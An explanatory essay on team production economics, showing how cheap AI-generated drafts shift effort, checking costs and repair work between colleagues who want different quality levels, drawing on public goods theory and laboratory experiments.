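# How cheap AI output changes effort and quality in teams whose members want different things

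## What is the problem, and what has AI changed?

Team production is work in which several people jointly make one output, so each person's contribution is hard to separate from the result. Examples range from a report that two students write for a shared mark to a software release or a grant application. Economists have studied such work for decades, mostly focusing on the reason each member has to leave some of the work to the others when everyone shares the result. This problem grows when members disagree about how good the result needs to be. AI systems that write text and code add another problem, because a member can now produce a respectable-looking share of the work in minutes, but somebody still has to read it.

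Of the two students, Ines wants a top mark and Karl wants to pass. They agree to write half of a twenty-page report each and merge the halves on Sunday evening, and they will get the same mark whatever each of them did. The teacher sees only the merged document. If the argument is muddled, the teacher cannot easily tell whether Ines set it up badly or Karl developed it badly, and once they have edited each other's paragraphs, the fault may not belong clearly to either of them.

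The quality of the report is a public good for this pair, meaning that both members enjoy it whether or not they helped to supply it. If Ines earns the top mark, Karl gets it on his transcript too, and she can't prevent that. This allows free-riding, which means contributing less because others will supply what is missing. On Sunday evening, Ines can't tell whether Karl is free-riding or just wants less from the report. If he would write the same thin ten pages working alone, he just wants less. He free-rides only to the extent that he cuts his effort because he knows Ines won't let a weak half go in.

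Each student also has a quality target, the level of quality beyond which they no longer find more effort worthwhile. Karl's target is near the pass mark. He would happily accept a better report but wouldn't give up another evening for it. When his half falls short of Ines's target, she faces repair, the work of bringing someone else's contribution up to one's own quality target.

Passable work is just good enough that its author does not appear to have shirked. The threshold therefore depends on what Ines and the teacher can notice, and has little to do with what Karl wants from the report. Karl may want to meet it even if he doesn't care about the mark, because he shares a seminar with Ines until June. If he promised ten pages, eight would not be passable, but ten fluent pages may well be, even if a few references don't support the claims they are cited for, as long as nobody checks them.

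Now suppose Karl hands in a passable half and Ines spends the night rewriting it. Karl gains nothing by working harder, because Ines will rewrite his half anyway. Ines would not be better off sleeping, since Karl won't improve the work himself and she wants the mark more than the sleep. Economists call this an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no member gains by changing only their own. The term means only that the arrangement is stable, so Ines may resent it bitterly and still repeat it on the next assignment.

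### Why members want different things

Karl's target may be low because he values quality less than Ines does. Perhaps the subject bores him and he takes no pride in a well-made report, while Ines would be embarrassed to put her name on a sloppy one.

It could come instead from how hard the work is for him. He may work night shifts, write slowly in a second language, or lack the background that lets Ines improve a page in ten minutes. A student in this position can care about the report as much as Ines does and still stop earlier, because each improvement takes him more effort.

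Or he may gain less from the result, for example if his degree programme records the course only as passed or failed while Ines needs the grade for a scholarship. This is common in offices, where one colleague's name goes on the cover or one colleague's bonus depends on the client's reaction, and the rest get their salaries either way.

A thin draft looks much the same whether its writer found the work exhausting, didn't care about it, or had nothing to gain from a better mark, and real people have a mix of these reasons. They are worth separating because AI affects them differently. AI directly reduces the effort that writing takes. If Karl stops early because writing in a second language exhausts him, a good writing tool may raise his target, since the next improvement now takes him minutes. If he stops early because he doesn't care, the same tool gets him to a passable draft sooner, and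 he stops there. If a better mark is worth nothing to him, making the work easier doesn't change that, and a change in the grading would do more than any change in the software.

### What has become cheap and what has not

Ten coherent pages used to cost Karl most of a weekend. They now cost him a prompt and a few minutes.

The price of AI output has fallen very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September summary for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over about three years. They used five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) in mathematics, the hard sciences and games such as chess. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In their example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question at the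 end of January 2025, and the price had fallen to 0.04 cents within eighteen months. Prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a level of performance, and the decline slows over the following two years. Roodman and Bye extend the 13-fold rate back to late 2021 using coarser evidence, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

AI mainly saves Karl the weekend he would have spent on the draft. Price was probably never an obstacle for him, because a ten-page draft already cost pennies in 2024. The falling price matters to him because the same pennies now buy a much better draft, or a draft plus several rounds of revision.

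The estimate also leaves out the checking cost, which is the time needed to find out whether a piece of work is sound (many papers call it verification cost). This matters a great deal to Ines, because a student report, unlike a benchmark question, doesn't come with an answer key, so somebody has to check it. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026), a position paper about scientific publishing, the checker has to pick out the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions that the author left unstated, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. The author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to do the checking again. In a team of five, the other four may each have to go through Karl's section, or else agree on one person who will. Whoever is supposed to read it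 still has to choose whether to do so, and economists model the incentives for that choice separately.

Ma's explanation of why prose is so slow to check applies well beyond science. A writer starts with something like a network of claims and evidence and writes it out as paragraphs, and the checker has to rebuild the network from them. When a language model wrote the text, nobody on the team may ever have had that network in mind. Ines used to be able to ask Karl why he had put a certain figure on page six, but he may not know if a model wrote the page.

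Ines can hand some of the checking to AI as well. Ma is sceptical, partly because automated tools still catch too few of the significant errors in manuscripts to serve as a filter, and partly because a better generator lets one person produce many more documents while a checker must still work through them one at a time. The first reason is stronger, because a checker that worked well and cost little to run could check every draft a team produced.

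How well such checkers work depends partly on what they have to inspect. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate the grading of the Remote Labor Index. This benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. The developers tuned an automated judge on older models, then applied it to two newer ones. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted between two and three times as many projects as the human evaluators did. Proper inspection required opening the files in professional software and using that software competently, which was what the agents were weakest at.

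Checking takes much less work where a formal test exists. A mathematician can run a proof through a proof checker such as Lean, and Ma's proposal that authors record their claims and evidence as a graph borrows from the way Lean users break a long theorem into small pieces. Most of what teams write has no such test. It seems to have become somewhat easier to check a joint report for routine errors, but hardly any easier to check whether its argument holds.

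The ratio of writing effort to checking effort matters even if neither writer nor reader behaves differently. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), if a researcher can produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and journal reviewers' capacity stays fixed, the time available to check each manuscript falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. On a smaller scale, Karl can now send Ines three alternative versions of his half, but she has no more time on Sunday evening to check them.

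### The finished page as evidence of effort

Ines could once infer quite a lot from ten coherent pages by Karl. He might have got things wrong, but he could hardly have written them without reading some of the material and spending several hours on it. Economists call such pages a signal, meaning something visible from which others infer something they cannot see. A signal is informative only while it is hard to fake. *The Generative AI Gold Rush* describes the coherent manuscript as a weak signal of effort, which seems right, since plenty of laborious work was always bad. Ma likewise calls the effort that production used to take a rough filter. Teams relied on it anyway, mostly without thinking about it.

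*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research that people delegate largely to AI agents, uses the term "polished mediocrity" for what agents produce by default: clean figures, tidy references and smooth prose, however thin the underlying study. The paper also notes that a rough draft used to carry hints about the effort behind it. A clumsy paragraph or a half-finished table showed Ines where her teammate Karl had struggled, so she knew where to start. Now that all ten pages are equally polished, she has to suspect all of them equally.

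One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, made with an image generator, and an untextured, malformed 3D model. The model's flaws weren't visible in the picture, so an evaluator had to open the 3D file to find them.

A similar problem arises in hiring, where employers have long inferred effort from documents. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines written applications on a freelance platform and reports that, after language models arrived, the effort applicants put in no longer predicted how good their applications looked. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies cover letters on Freelancer, an online marketplace, where employers responded by giving more weight to applicants' past work. Ines can do something similar if she has worked with Karl before. In a team that a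 teacher put together last week, she has no record to go on, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* predicts worse consequences where people lack a credible substitute for the written evidence.

This changes how useful passable work is to the rest of the team. When it took several hours of reading and writing to look as if you had done your share, even a partner who didn't care about the result had to produce some real material, which Ines could build on. The standard for looking diligent may not have changed, but Karl can now meet it without reading anything. One result is what people have begun to call workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to check, repair or redo. Researchers have used surveys to estimate how much of it reaches colleagues.

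AI does not necessarily lead people to put less real effort into their work. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models an author who divides limited time between the substance of a paper and its presentation. When AI makes polishing easier, presentation becomes more attractive and draws time away from substance. When AI makes the research easier to carry out, the author has more reason to work on substance, though this effect is limited because AI in the model does not remove the effort of having an original idea and making sense of it. Which effect is stronger depends on the circumstances. The model covers authors and journals, and leaves out teammates who might make up for someone else's reduced effort. Still, it shows that Ines, who has the same software as Karl, could put the hours she saves on drafting into a better argument.

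### Why the date of a finding matters

How much repair Karl's half needs depends on the model he used, and the models have improved quickly. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work and measures how often AI matches human professionals on projects. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). By the following July, the Center for AI Safety's figure for the best model was 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

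Even so, the best models leave work for a careful colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI output on their organisation's regular tasks by the standards they apply to employees. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and a person would have had to find and fix each mistake. They had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

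A study of people using the AI tools of 2024 or early 2025 observed them working with noticeably worse drafts than they would receive today. Better drafts contain fewer errors and need less repair, but the remaining errors are surrounded by more convincing text and may take longer to find. The problems the study found have therefore not necessarily shrunk. Findings about how many hours a recipient loses to a bad AI draft will go out of date quickly, and it is hard to guess whether the hours will rise or fall. Findings about who ends up doing the rewriting should last longer, because they depend more on what team members want and what they can see of each other's work.

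## Without AI, who does the work when members disagree about quality?

Economists worked out who ends up repairing shared work long before AI could write the draft. In their simplest case, two colleagues, Lee and Noor, are writing one report. Either can do any part of it, and the report's quality is the sum of their contributions. Each point of quality takes ten minutes of work, whoever does it. Lee's quality target is 40 points and Noor's is 80. If each acts only in their own interest, Noor supplies all 80 points and Lee supplies none.

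### Why Noor does everything

Noor's and Lee's targets depend on how much time each would give up for another point of quality. Say that Noor would give up 20 minutes for the first point, and Lee would give up 15. Later points are worth less, because a sensible writer fixes the worst faults first. For both of them, the value of the next point falls by one minute for every eight points the report already has. Working alone, Lee would stop at 40 points, where the next point is worth ten minutes to him (15 − 40/8), the same as the time it takes to add. Noor would stop at 80 points (20 − 80/8).

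Suppose Noor and Lee each start by contributing 20 points. The report stands at 40 and Lee is satisfied, but the next point is worth 15 minutes to Noor and takes her ten, so she keeps working until the report reaches 80. She has now done 60 points and Lee 20. Lee sees that his last point took him ten minutes and raised the report from 79 to 80, which is worth only about five minutes to him. The same is true of most of his other points, and if he drops them all, Noor will replace them anyway. So on the next report he does nothing, and she does all 80 points.

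In the only equilibrium, Noor supplies all 80 and Lee supplies nothing. Lee's best choice is 40 minus whatever Noor supplies, or nothing if she supplies 40 or more. Noor's best choice is 80 minus whatever Lee supplies. Lee would work only if the finished report ended up at 40, but Noor would always bring it up to 80.

Noor works for 800 minutes, a little over 13 hours. The finished report is worth 1,200 minutes to her, so she gains 400, the same as she would have gained working alone. Lee does no work and gets a report worth 800 minutes to him. Working alone, he would have gained 100. The whole benefit of working together therefore goes to Lee.

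The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about interest groups in 1965. In his example, property owners lobby for a tax rebate, and the owner of a vast estate has far more reason to pay for the lobbying than the owner of a cottage, because the estate owner would save far more. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small", where the great are those with the most to gain. Olson regretted the moral overtones of "exploitation" and meant only that some people's sacrifices are out of proportion to their benefits. Those overtones don't suit Noor's case either, since Noor would rather do the whole report than have a worse one.

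Olson also argued that a member acting independently keeps working until their share of the group's gain from one more unit equals the effort needed to produce it. When the report stands at 80, one more point takes ten minutes of work and is worth ten minutes to Noor and five to Lee. Noor stops there, although the pair would gain from going on to 100. With three more colleagues like Lee, the next point would be worth 30 minutes to the team, but Noor would still stop at 80. This is why Olson expected larger groups to fall further short of what would be best for them.

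In this model, disagreement harms the division of the work but can raise the quality of the report. If Lee and Noor both had a target of 60, the report would end at 60. With targets of 40 and 80, it ends at 80, because quality depends on the highest target in the team, not the average.

### When someone else does the work

The member with the highest target isn't necessarily the one who cares most, because targets also depend on how fast each person works. Suppose Noor now needs 18 minutes per point, while Lee still needs ten. Working alone, she would stop at 16 points, because the next one is worth only 18 minutes to her. Lee's target is higher, at 40, so he supplies all 40 points. Noor supplies none and free-rides on his work, even though every improvement is worth more to her than to him.

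The argument also assumes that the two choose independently and cannot bargain. If Noor could go on holiday before starting, with no way to reach the file until after the deadline, Lee would have to write the 40 points he wants. Noor would come back to a report worth 700 minutes to her without having done any work, which is better than the 400 she gains by doing everything. But if Lee expects her to look at the file the night before the deadline, he will wait for her to fix it. Much of what happens in real teams probably depends on who can convince the others that they will be unavailable.

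Another simplification is that Noor minds an extra hour of work equally whether she has already worked two hours or twelve. In practice, the more of her week the report takes, the more she values each remaining hour. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) analysed a general model in which people with limited wealth each decide how much to give to something they all enjoy. Under very weak assumptions, the model has exactly one equilibrium, in which several people may contribute. Their best-known result is that moving a little wealth from one contributor to another leaves the total amount given unchanged.

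The result is easier to see with hours instead of money. Two colleagues with identical tastes have 12 spare hours each. Each is content when their combined hours on the report equal the hours he or she has left. They work four hours each, so the report gets eight hours and each has eight left. Their manager then moves an hour of other duties from one to the other, so that they have 13 and 11 spare hours. The first now works five hours and the second three, but the report still gets eight hours and each colleague still has eight left.

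A larger transfer does change the outcome, because one colleague stops contributing. If one has 18 spare hours and the other has 6, the busier one already has less time left than he would like and does nothing. The other works nine hours, and the report is slightly better than before. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also examined how far government provision displaces private giving, and outside help has a similar effect on Lee and Noor. If an assistant contributes 20 points, Noor cuts her own contribution to 60 and the quality stays at 80.

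### What people do with tokens

Economists usually test these ideas with the public goods game, in which tokens stand in for effort. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used, four people receive 20 tokens each. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project, and each then earns

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

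Suppose the four put in 4, 5, 6 and 8 tokens. The project then holds 23 tokens and pays each person 9.2. The person who gave 4 ends with 25.2, and the person who gave 8 ends with 21.2. If all four had given everything, each would have earned 32, and if nobody had given anything, each would have kept 20. But a token in the project returns only 0.4 to its giver, so someone who wants only money gives nothing, whatever the others do. If the other three give everything, the person who gives nothing earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

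Purely selfish players would therefore contribute nothing from the start, but real players start well above zero and then contribute less over time. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran ten rounds with 140 students in Zurich, using the same payoffs and reshuffling the groups after every round. The average contribution started at about 8 of the 20 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 of a token a round, a trend that reaches about 2 by the end.

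Explaining why requires knowing how people respond to each other, which ordinary play doesn't show very clearly, so Fischbacher and colleagues asked directly. Each of their 44 students first chose a contribution in the usual way. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three members of their group gave 0 tokens on average, then 1, and so on up to 20. A four-sided die picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three gave what they had first chosen, so every entry could cost real money. They played only once, so nobody could be giving to encourage generosity later.

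Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more. Another 13 entered zero in every row of their tables, contributing nothing whatever the others gave. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered them again, and the remaining three fit none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and only 12% of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average.

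That small shortfall is enough to bring contributions down. Fischbacher and Gächter had their 140 students fill in the same kind of table and also state, in each of the ten rounds, what they expected the others to give. Of these students, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Each round, their expectations moved part of the way towards what they had just seen. When the two economists simulated the game with players who exactly matched what they expected from others, contributions stayed at 8 tokens. When all the simulated players followed the average table instead, so none was a pure free rider, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory.

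In the average table, a player gives about 1 token plus 0.425 of whatever the others give. If everyone gives 8 and expects the others to do the same again, each will give about 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1. Contributions actually fell more slowly, because people's expectations lagged behind what they saw. Free riders speed up the decline, and in the simulations they mattered mainly in the last rounds, when contributions would otherwise have levelled off.

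In the theory, Noor does more when Lee does less, because she still wants her 80 points. A conditional cooperator who saw Lee do less would also cut back, and the report would get worse. The standard game can't show which reaction would be stronger in a real team. Each token a player contributes always returns less than one token to that player, so no player has a quality target to maintain, and a selfish player never has a reason to make up for what others don't contribute. A better test needs players who gain different amounts from contributing.

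### Groups in which some members gain more

Fisher, Isaac and colleagues (1995), in *Heterogenous demand for public goods*, put two kinds of player into groups of four. Two members got back 75% of what they would have earned by keeping a token when they put it in the shared account, and the other two got back 30%, so a selfish player of either kind should give nothing. Ten groups played ten rounds, then members swapped positions and played ten more.

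Members with the higher return gave more on average in all 20 rounds, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the first ten rounds and in all of the last ten. Fisher and colleagues called anyone who gave less than a third of their tokens a strong free rider. By that definition, 87.5% of the players were strong free riders while they had the low return, and 37.5% were while they had the high one.

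The economists also tested whether reluctant members make keen ones give less, an effect they called "poisoning of the well". In earlier groups where everyone had the high return, 25% were strong free riders. The rise to 37.5% fits that effect but was too small to rule out chance. Some additional tests did find that high-return players gave less in mixed groups. Overall, a player's own return explained far more than the other players' returns did.

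The shared account paid every player the same amount, but low-return players earned 2 cents for each token they kept, compared with 0.8 cents for the others. They are like Lee if he valued a good report as much as Noor does but had a better use for his evening.

*Heterogeneity and cooperation* (Kölle, 2015) comes closer to the case where Lee cares less. In the experiment, 138 students in Cologne played in fixed groups of three, again with 20 tokens a round. In the ordinary groups, each token contributed paid 0.5 to every member. In a second set of groups, one member valued the project more and received 1.5 for every token anyone contributed, while the other two still received 0.5. In a third set, one member was more capable, and each token that member contributed paid 1.5 to everyone in the group.

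The keen member and the capable member each get back 1.5 for every token they put in. If all players are selfish, a member with that return should contribute all 20 tokens, and the other two, who are in the position of Noor and Lee, should contribute nothing. Average contributions in Kölle's first ten rounds, before he let members fine one another, were rather different from this prediction.

| Group | Keen or capable member gave | Each other member gave | Group average | Keen or capable member earned | Each other member earned |
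|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | – | 9.5 | 9.5 | – | 24.8 |
| One member values the project more | 15.9 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 47.1 | 28.0 |
| One member is more capable | 16.2 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 40.7 | 44.3 |

Olson's pattern appears in the groups with one keen member. She gave more than half of the tokens in a group of three, and the other two gave about a third less than people in ordinary groups. But the other two still gave some tokens, and she kept some of hers even though each one she kept reduced her earnings by half a token. There is weak evidence that she gave less after rounds in which the other two had given less. Having a keen member did not raise the group's average contribution, because the others' lower contributions offset her higher ones. Contributions also fell over the rounds, as they did in ordinary groups.

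The groups with a more capable member did much better than the groups with a member who valued the project more. Their other two members gave twice as much, and contributions held up until the last round. Kölle's explanation is that when one member is only more capable, equal contributions lead to equal earnings. When one member values the project more, she earns more even if everyone gives the same, and each token the others add widens the gap. In those groups, the other two responded to each other's contributions but hardly at all to hers.

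For a team like Lee and Noor's, this suggests that Noor's reason for working harder matters a great deal. If she does more because she is good at the work and everyone benefits equally, Lee may well try to keep up. If she does more because the report will get her promoted, he has less reason to keep up and may feel that the extra work is her responsibility. The experiment can't show how Lee would react if Noor simply preferred a better report, because the extra benefit in the experiment was money, and the other participants could see who collected it.

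*Human cooperation in groups* (van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues, 2015) found that most people contribute less when their group members' contributions vary more. If one member of a five-person team does nothing and another does double, the other three might therefore do less than they would if everyone contributed equally. Members who benefit unequally may also disagree about what a fair share is. In *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues, 2020), groups cooperated despite such disagreements, in a game that allowed members to punish each other.

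### What tokens leave out

Tokens are a poor stand-in for skill. Kölle's capable members come closest to skilled ones, but even their tokens differed from the others' only in number. In a real report, some parts can be done only by particular people. If Lee is the only one who understands the accounts, Noor can't replace his pages however badly she wants to, and the prediction that she supplies all 80 points fails. Lee then has some power over the report's quality, so his low target affects everyone.

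The basic theory also leaves out pride, since it assumes that Noor cares only how good the report is and not who made it good. Bernheim (1986) showed that this assumption has untenable implications when economists apply it to voluntary giving. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if donors cared only about the total, the fraction of people who give would shrink towards zero as the population grew, which doesn't match how people give to real charities. People evidently value the act of contributing. Lee might write ten points' worth of the report because he would be ashamed to have written none. Pride could also make the division of work worse, if Noor rewrites sound paragraphs because she wants them to be hers.

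Fischbacher and Gächter largely excluded reputation by keeping their players anonymous, so that even those who met again in a later round could not know it. Lee and Noor, however, share an office. If Lee does nothing this time, Noor may refuse to work with him again, or tell other people why, which gives him a reason to contribute that the formula leaves out. But Noor's reputation can also work against her, because colleagues who know she always fixes the report have more reason to leave it to her.

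A token also can't be badly made. In Kölle's experiment, a reluctant member's token was worth as much as one from any other member with the same ability, and after each round every member learned exactly what the others had given. Nobody had to spend time checking contributions the way Noor has to check Lee's pages.

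## What does theory predict when passable work costs nothing?

Suppose Noor and Lee get a free AI draft worth 50 points toward their joint report, and both can see exactly how good it is. Noor adds 30 points instead of 80, Lee still adds none, and the report still ends at 80. The assistant's points had the same effect in the earlier example, as does outside money in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model of voluntary giving.

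Noor now works five hours instead of a little over thirteen. Lee gains nothing, because he already had an 80-point report without working for it. In this simplest case, the person who was doing the work gets the whole benefit of AI.

The prediction changes if AI speeds up every improvement instead of supplying the first 50 points. If each point takes five minutes instead of ten, Noor's quality target rises from 80 to 120 and Lee's from 40 to 80. Noor still does all the work, but the report gets much better. A free draft saves her time on the first 50 points, but quality stays at 80 because each further point still takes her ten minutes.

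### When each colleague hands in half

Real drafts have faults that nobody has found yet, and colleagues usually divide the work. The next example adds both features, with new numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Raising the quality of either half of the report by ten points takes an hour by hand. Noor would spend up to an hour and a half on each ten-point gain until that half reaches 80. Lee wants no more than 40, and he spends four hours writing his half to that level because handing in less would look like shirking. Noor spends eight hours on her own half and four more raising Lee's from 40 to 80. The repair is worthwhile because those 40 points are worth six hours to her. The faults in Lee's half are easy to see, so finding them takes almost no time.

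Now AI gives each of them a free draft worth 50. Both drafts read well. Noor knows roughly how good such drafts are but not where their faults are, and she can't improve a draft until she has found them. Checking her own draft takes her an hour, and checking Lee's takes her *c* hours. Lee's draft is already better than he needs, so he hands it in untouched.

Once Noor has found the faults in Lee's half, she needs three hours to raise it from 50 to 80, and the improvement is worth four and a half hours to her. She therefore repairs it only if the checking time, *c*, is at most an hour and a half.

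If Lee's half is mostly tables that Noor can compare with the accounts, *c* might be half an hour. She then works seven and a half hours, four on her own half and three and a half on his, and quality stays at 80. The pair used to need 16 hours for the same report. Both now work less, but Noor's share of the work has risen from three quarters to all of it.

If Lee's half is a long argument from sources Noor hasn't read, *c* might be three hours, and repair would take six. She could instead discard his draft, prompt a new one, check it in an hour and improve it in three. The four hours are still worth it to her, but only someone who knows the subject can check a new draft that quickly. If Noor doesn't know it, Lee's half stays at 50. When Lee wrote by hand, his draft was worse, but Noor would have raised it to 80.

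| Case | Lee's hours | Noor's hours | Lee's half ends at | Noor's half ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4 | 12 | 80 | 80 |
| AI drafts worth 50, Lee's takes half an hour to check | 0 | 7.5 | 80 | 80 |
| AI drafts worth 50, Lee's takes three hours to check, Noor knows the subject | 0 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| AI drafts worth 50, Lee's takes three hours to check, Noor doesn't know the subject | 0 | 4 | 50 | 80 |

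The last case is wasteful if Lee does know the subject. He could check his own draft and mark the faults in an hour, and Noor could then fix them in three hours. She would gladly do an hour of his other work in return. Without that trade, Lee has no reason to spend the hour, since he doesn't want the improvement.

In this illustration, better AI can make the finished report worse. Noor takes an hour to repair every ten missing points, and the repair is worth an hour and a half to her, so she gains half an hour. She will therefore spend up to an hour and a half checking a draft worth 50, which is missing 30 points, but only up to an hour checking a draft worth 60, which is missing 20. If Lee's half takes 72 minutes to check, Noor checks the draft worth 50 and repairs it to 80, but she leaves the better draft at 60.

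This problem ends once drafts are good enough. If both drafts are worth 85, they exceed everyone's target, and the pair could hand in the report without doing any work. But Noor can only tell a draft worth 85 from one worth 50 by checking it. If she checks both, she spends 1 + *c* hours and changes nothing. If she doesn't, she relies on the tool's past record, and how much she should check given that record is a separate problem.

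### How a little help can reduce effort a lot

*Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) found that free AI can lower the quality of shared work even without hidden faults, when everyone knows what the AI contributes and nobody has to check it.

In their model, a manager picks a team for a shared project. Each member chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and decides whether to use AI, which is free. Effort and AI use determine each member's contribution, and the contributions together produce a shared benefit. Each member receives a fixed share of the benefit and bears the cost of their own effort. The manager keeps the rest, and AI replaces anyone the manager leaves out.

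The benefit can be a sum of the contributions, a product of them, or a mixture. In each case, a colleague's extra work either makes a member's work more valuable or leaves its value unchanged, so, unlike Noor, no member eases off when others do more. The game may have several equilibria. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that the team reaches the one with the most effort, which is also best for every member.

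They give an example with two players, each of whom receives 30% of the benefit:

benefit = 8 × √*e*₁ × √(*e*₂ + 0.2*g*)

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two efforts, and *g* is 1 if the second player uses AI and 0 otherwise. AI doesn't help the first player. Effort lowers the first player's payoff by ln(1 + *e*₁) and the second player's by 3 ln(1 + *e*₂), three times as much for the same effort.

Without AI, the first player works at full effort and the second at 0.25, so the benefit is 8 × 1 × √0.25 = 4. With AI, the second player could match the old contribution with an effort of 0.05, because AI supplies the other 0.2. Instead, the second player's effort falls to 0 while the first player still works at full effort, so the benefit falls to 8 × 1 × √0.2, or about 3.58.

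Noor would have topped up the contribution, but the second player doesn't, because under this formula the first bit of effort costs the most. The cost per unit starts at 3 and falls to 2.4 by the time effort reaches 0.25. When the player works by hand, the early gains are large enough to justify the high initial cost, and the player stops where a little more effort brings in exactly what it costs. With AI, the player already has those early gains, so adding effort would bring in less than 2.7 per unit and cost about 3. If all effort cost 2.4 per unit, the player would add the missing 0.05 and the benefit would stay at 4.

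Some real work requires this kind of upfront effort. People who write a whole section by hand have read the sources by the time they finish, but they may have to read the same sources before they can make even a small improvement to an AI draft. Noor's checking has a similar effect, since she spends time on it before the draft gets any better.

In the example, the group is better off overall with AI, even though the project's benefit is lower. After subtracting both players' effort costs, the total payoff rises from about 2.64 to 2.88, because the second player's effort costs fall by more than the project's benefit does. Only the second player gains, with a payoff that doubles from 0.53 to 1.07. The first player's payoff falls from 0.51 to 0.38 and the manager's from 1.6 to 1.43.

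Taitler and Ben-Porat's most striking claim is that effort can fall from its maximum to zero when AI helps only slightly. They prove it with another two-player game, in which each player receives a quarter of the benefit:

benefit = 4 × *e*₁ × √(*e*₂ + *εg*)

The first player's effort costs nothing, so that player always works at full effort. The second player's effort costs √*e*₂. Without AI, the second player's share is also √*e*₂, so this player nets exactly zero at every level of effort. Taitler and Ben-Porat select the equilibrium with the most effort, so the second player works at full effort and the benefit is 4. If AI helps even a tiny amount, with *ε* = 0.0001, it contributes 0.01 on its own, on a scale where full effort by hand contributes 1. Any effort the second player adds then raises that player's share by slightly less than it costs, so the player stops working and the benefit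 falls to 0.04.

The benefit without AI is 100 times the benefit with it, or 1/√*ε*. Taitler and Ben-Porat call this ratio the price of generativity. In their formal statement, the ratio is less than 1/√*ε*, which would limit the damage instead of showing that it can be large. The proof arrives at exactly 1/√*ε*, and their conclusion needs the ratio to be at least that large, so the printed inequality seems to be reversed.

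The collapse is mathematically correct but fragile, because it requires a player who gained nothing from working even before AI. If the second player's share rises from 25% to 26%, full effort becomes strictly worthwhile and an AI contribution of 0.01 no longer changes anything. Effort collapses only once AI alone contributes about 0.04. The result is therefore most relevant to people who were barely willing to do the work by hand.

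Managers can cause a collapse too. In another of Taitler and Ben-Porat's examples, a manager earns 0.56 from a team of two. Replacing the second worker with AI would raise this to 1.34 if the first worker kept working, because the manager would no longer pay the second worker's share. But the first worker's effort was only worthwhile alongside the second worker's better contribution, so the first worker stops and the manager earns nothing.

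In 70% of 10,000 simulated games with twelve workers whose contributions are multiplied together, the manager did best by keeping ten to twelve of them. When the manager instead kept removing workers, assuming the others' effort would stay the same, about 80% of the games ended with no workers.

The result in the first example hardly depends on AI being free. The second player gains 0.54 by using AI, so any fee below that would leave the outcome unchanged. Having to check AI's output would not change it either, if the second player did the checking and it lowered their payoff by less than 0.54. Checking would matter much more if it fell to the first player, whose payoff AI has already reduced to 0.38. The model leaves out checking and counts AI's contribution in full even if nobody has looked at it. Members can improve only their own contributions, so the model also has nobody like Noor.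 If a colleague were able and willing to repair the second player's part, the benefit might not fall.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Noor's calculations treat the quality of a report as the sum of its parts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally made the same assumption about public goods, and described two alternatives. In a weakest-link task, overall quality is the quality of the worst part. A grant application is close to this if reviewers reject it for a single bad section. In a best-shot task, overall quality is the quality of the best contribution, as when several colleagues suggest titles and the team uses one of them.

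Free-riding should be least common in weakest-link tasks and most common in best-shot tasks. A member who does less in a weakest-link task lowers the whole result and their own benefit from it, and colleagues can't make up for it by doing more on their own parts. In a best-shot task, only the best contribution counts, so the other members gain nothing by contributing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports laboratory games that strongly confirmed this ordering when players chose one after another.

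Suppose Noor and Lee's report is a weakest-link task and neither can touch the other's half. Working by hand, Lee stops at 40, and Noor stops there too because anything more in her half would be wasted. AI drafts worth 50 raise the report to 50 and save both of them all their work. Passable AI work can therefore help a team a good deal when its least interested member holds it back and nobody else can repair that member's part.

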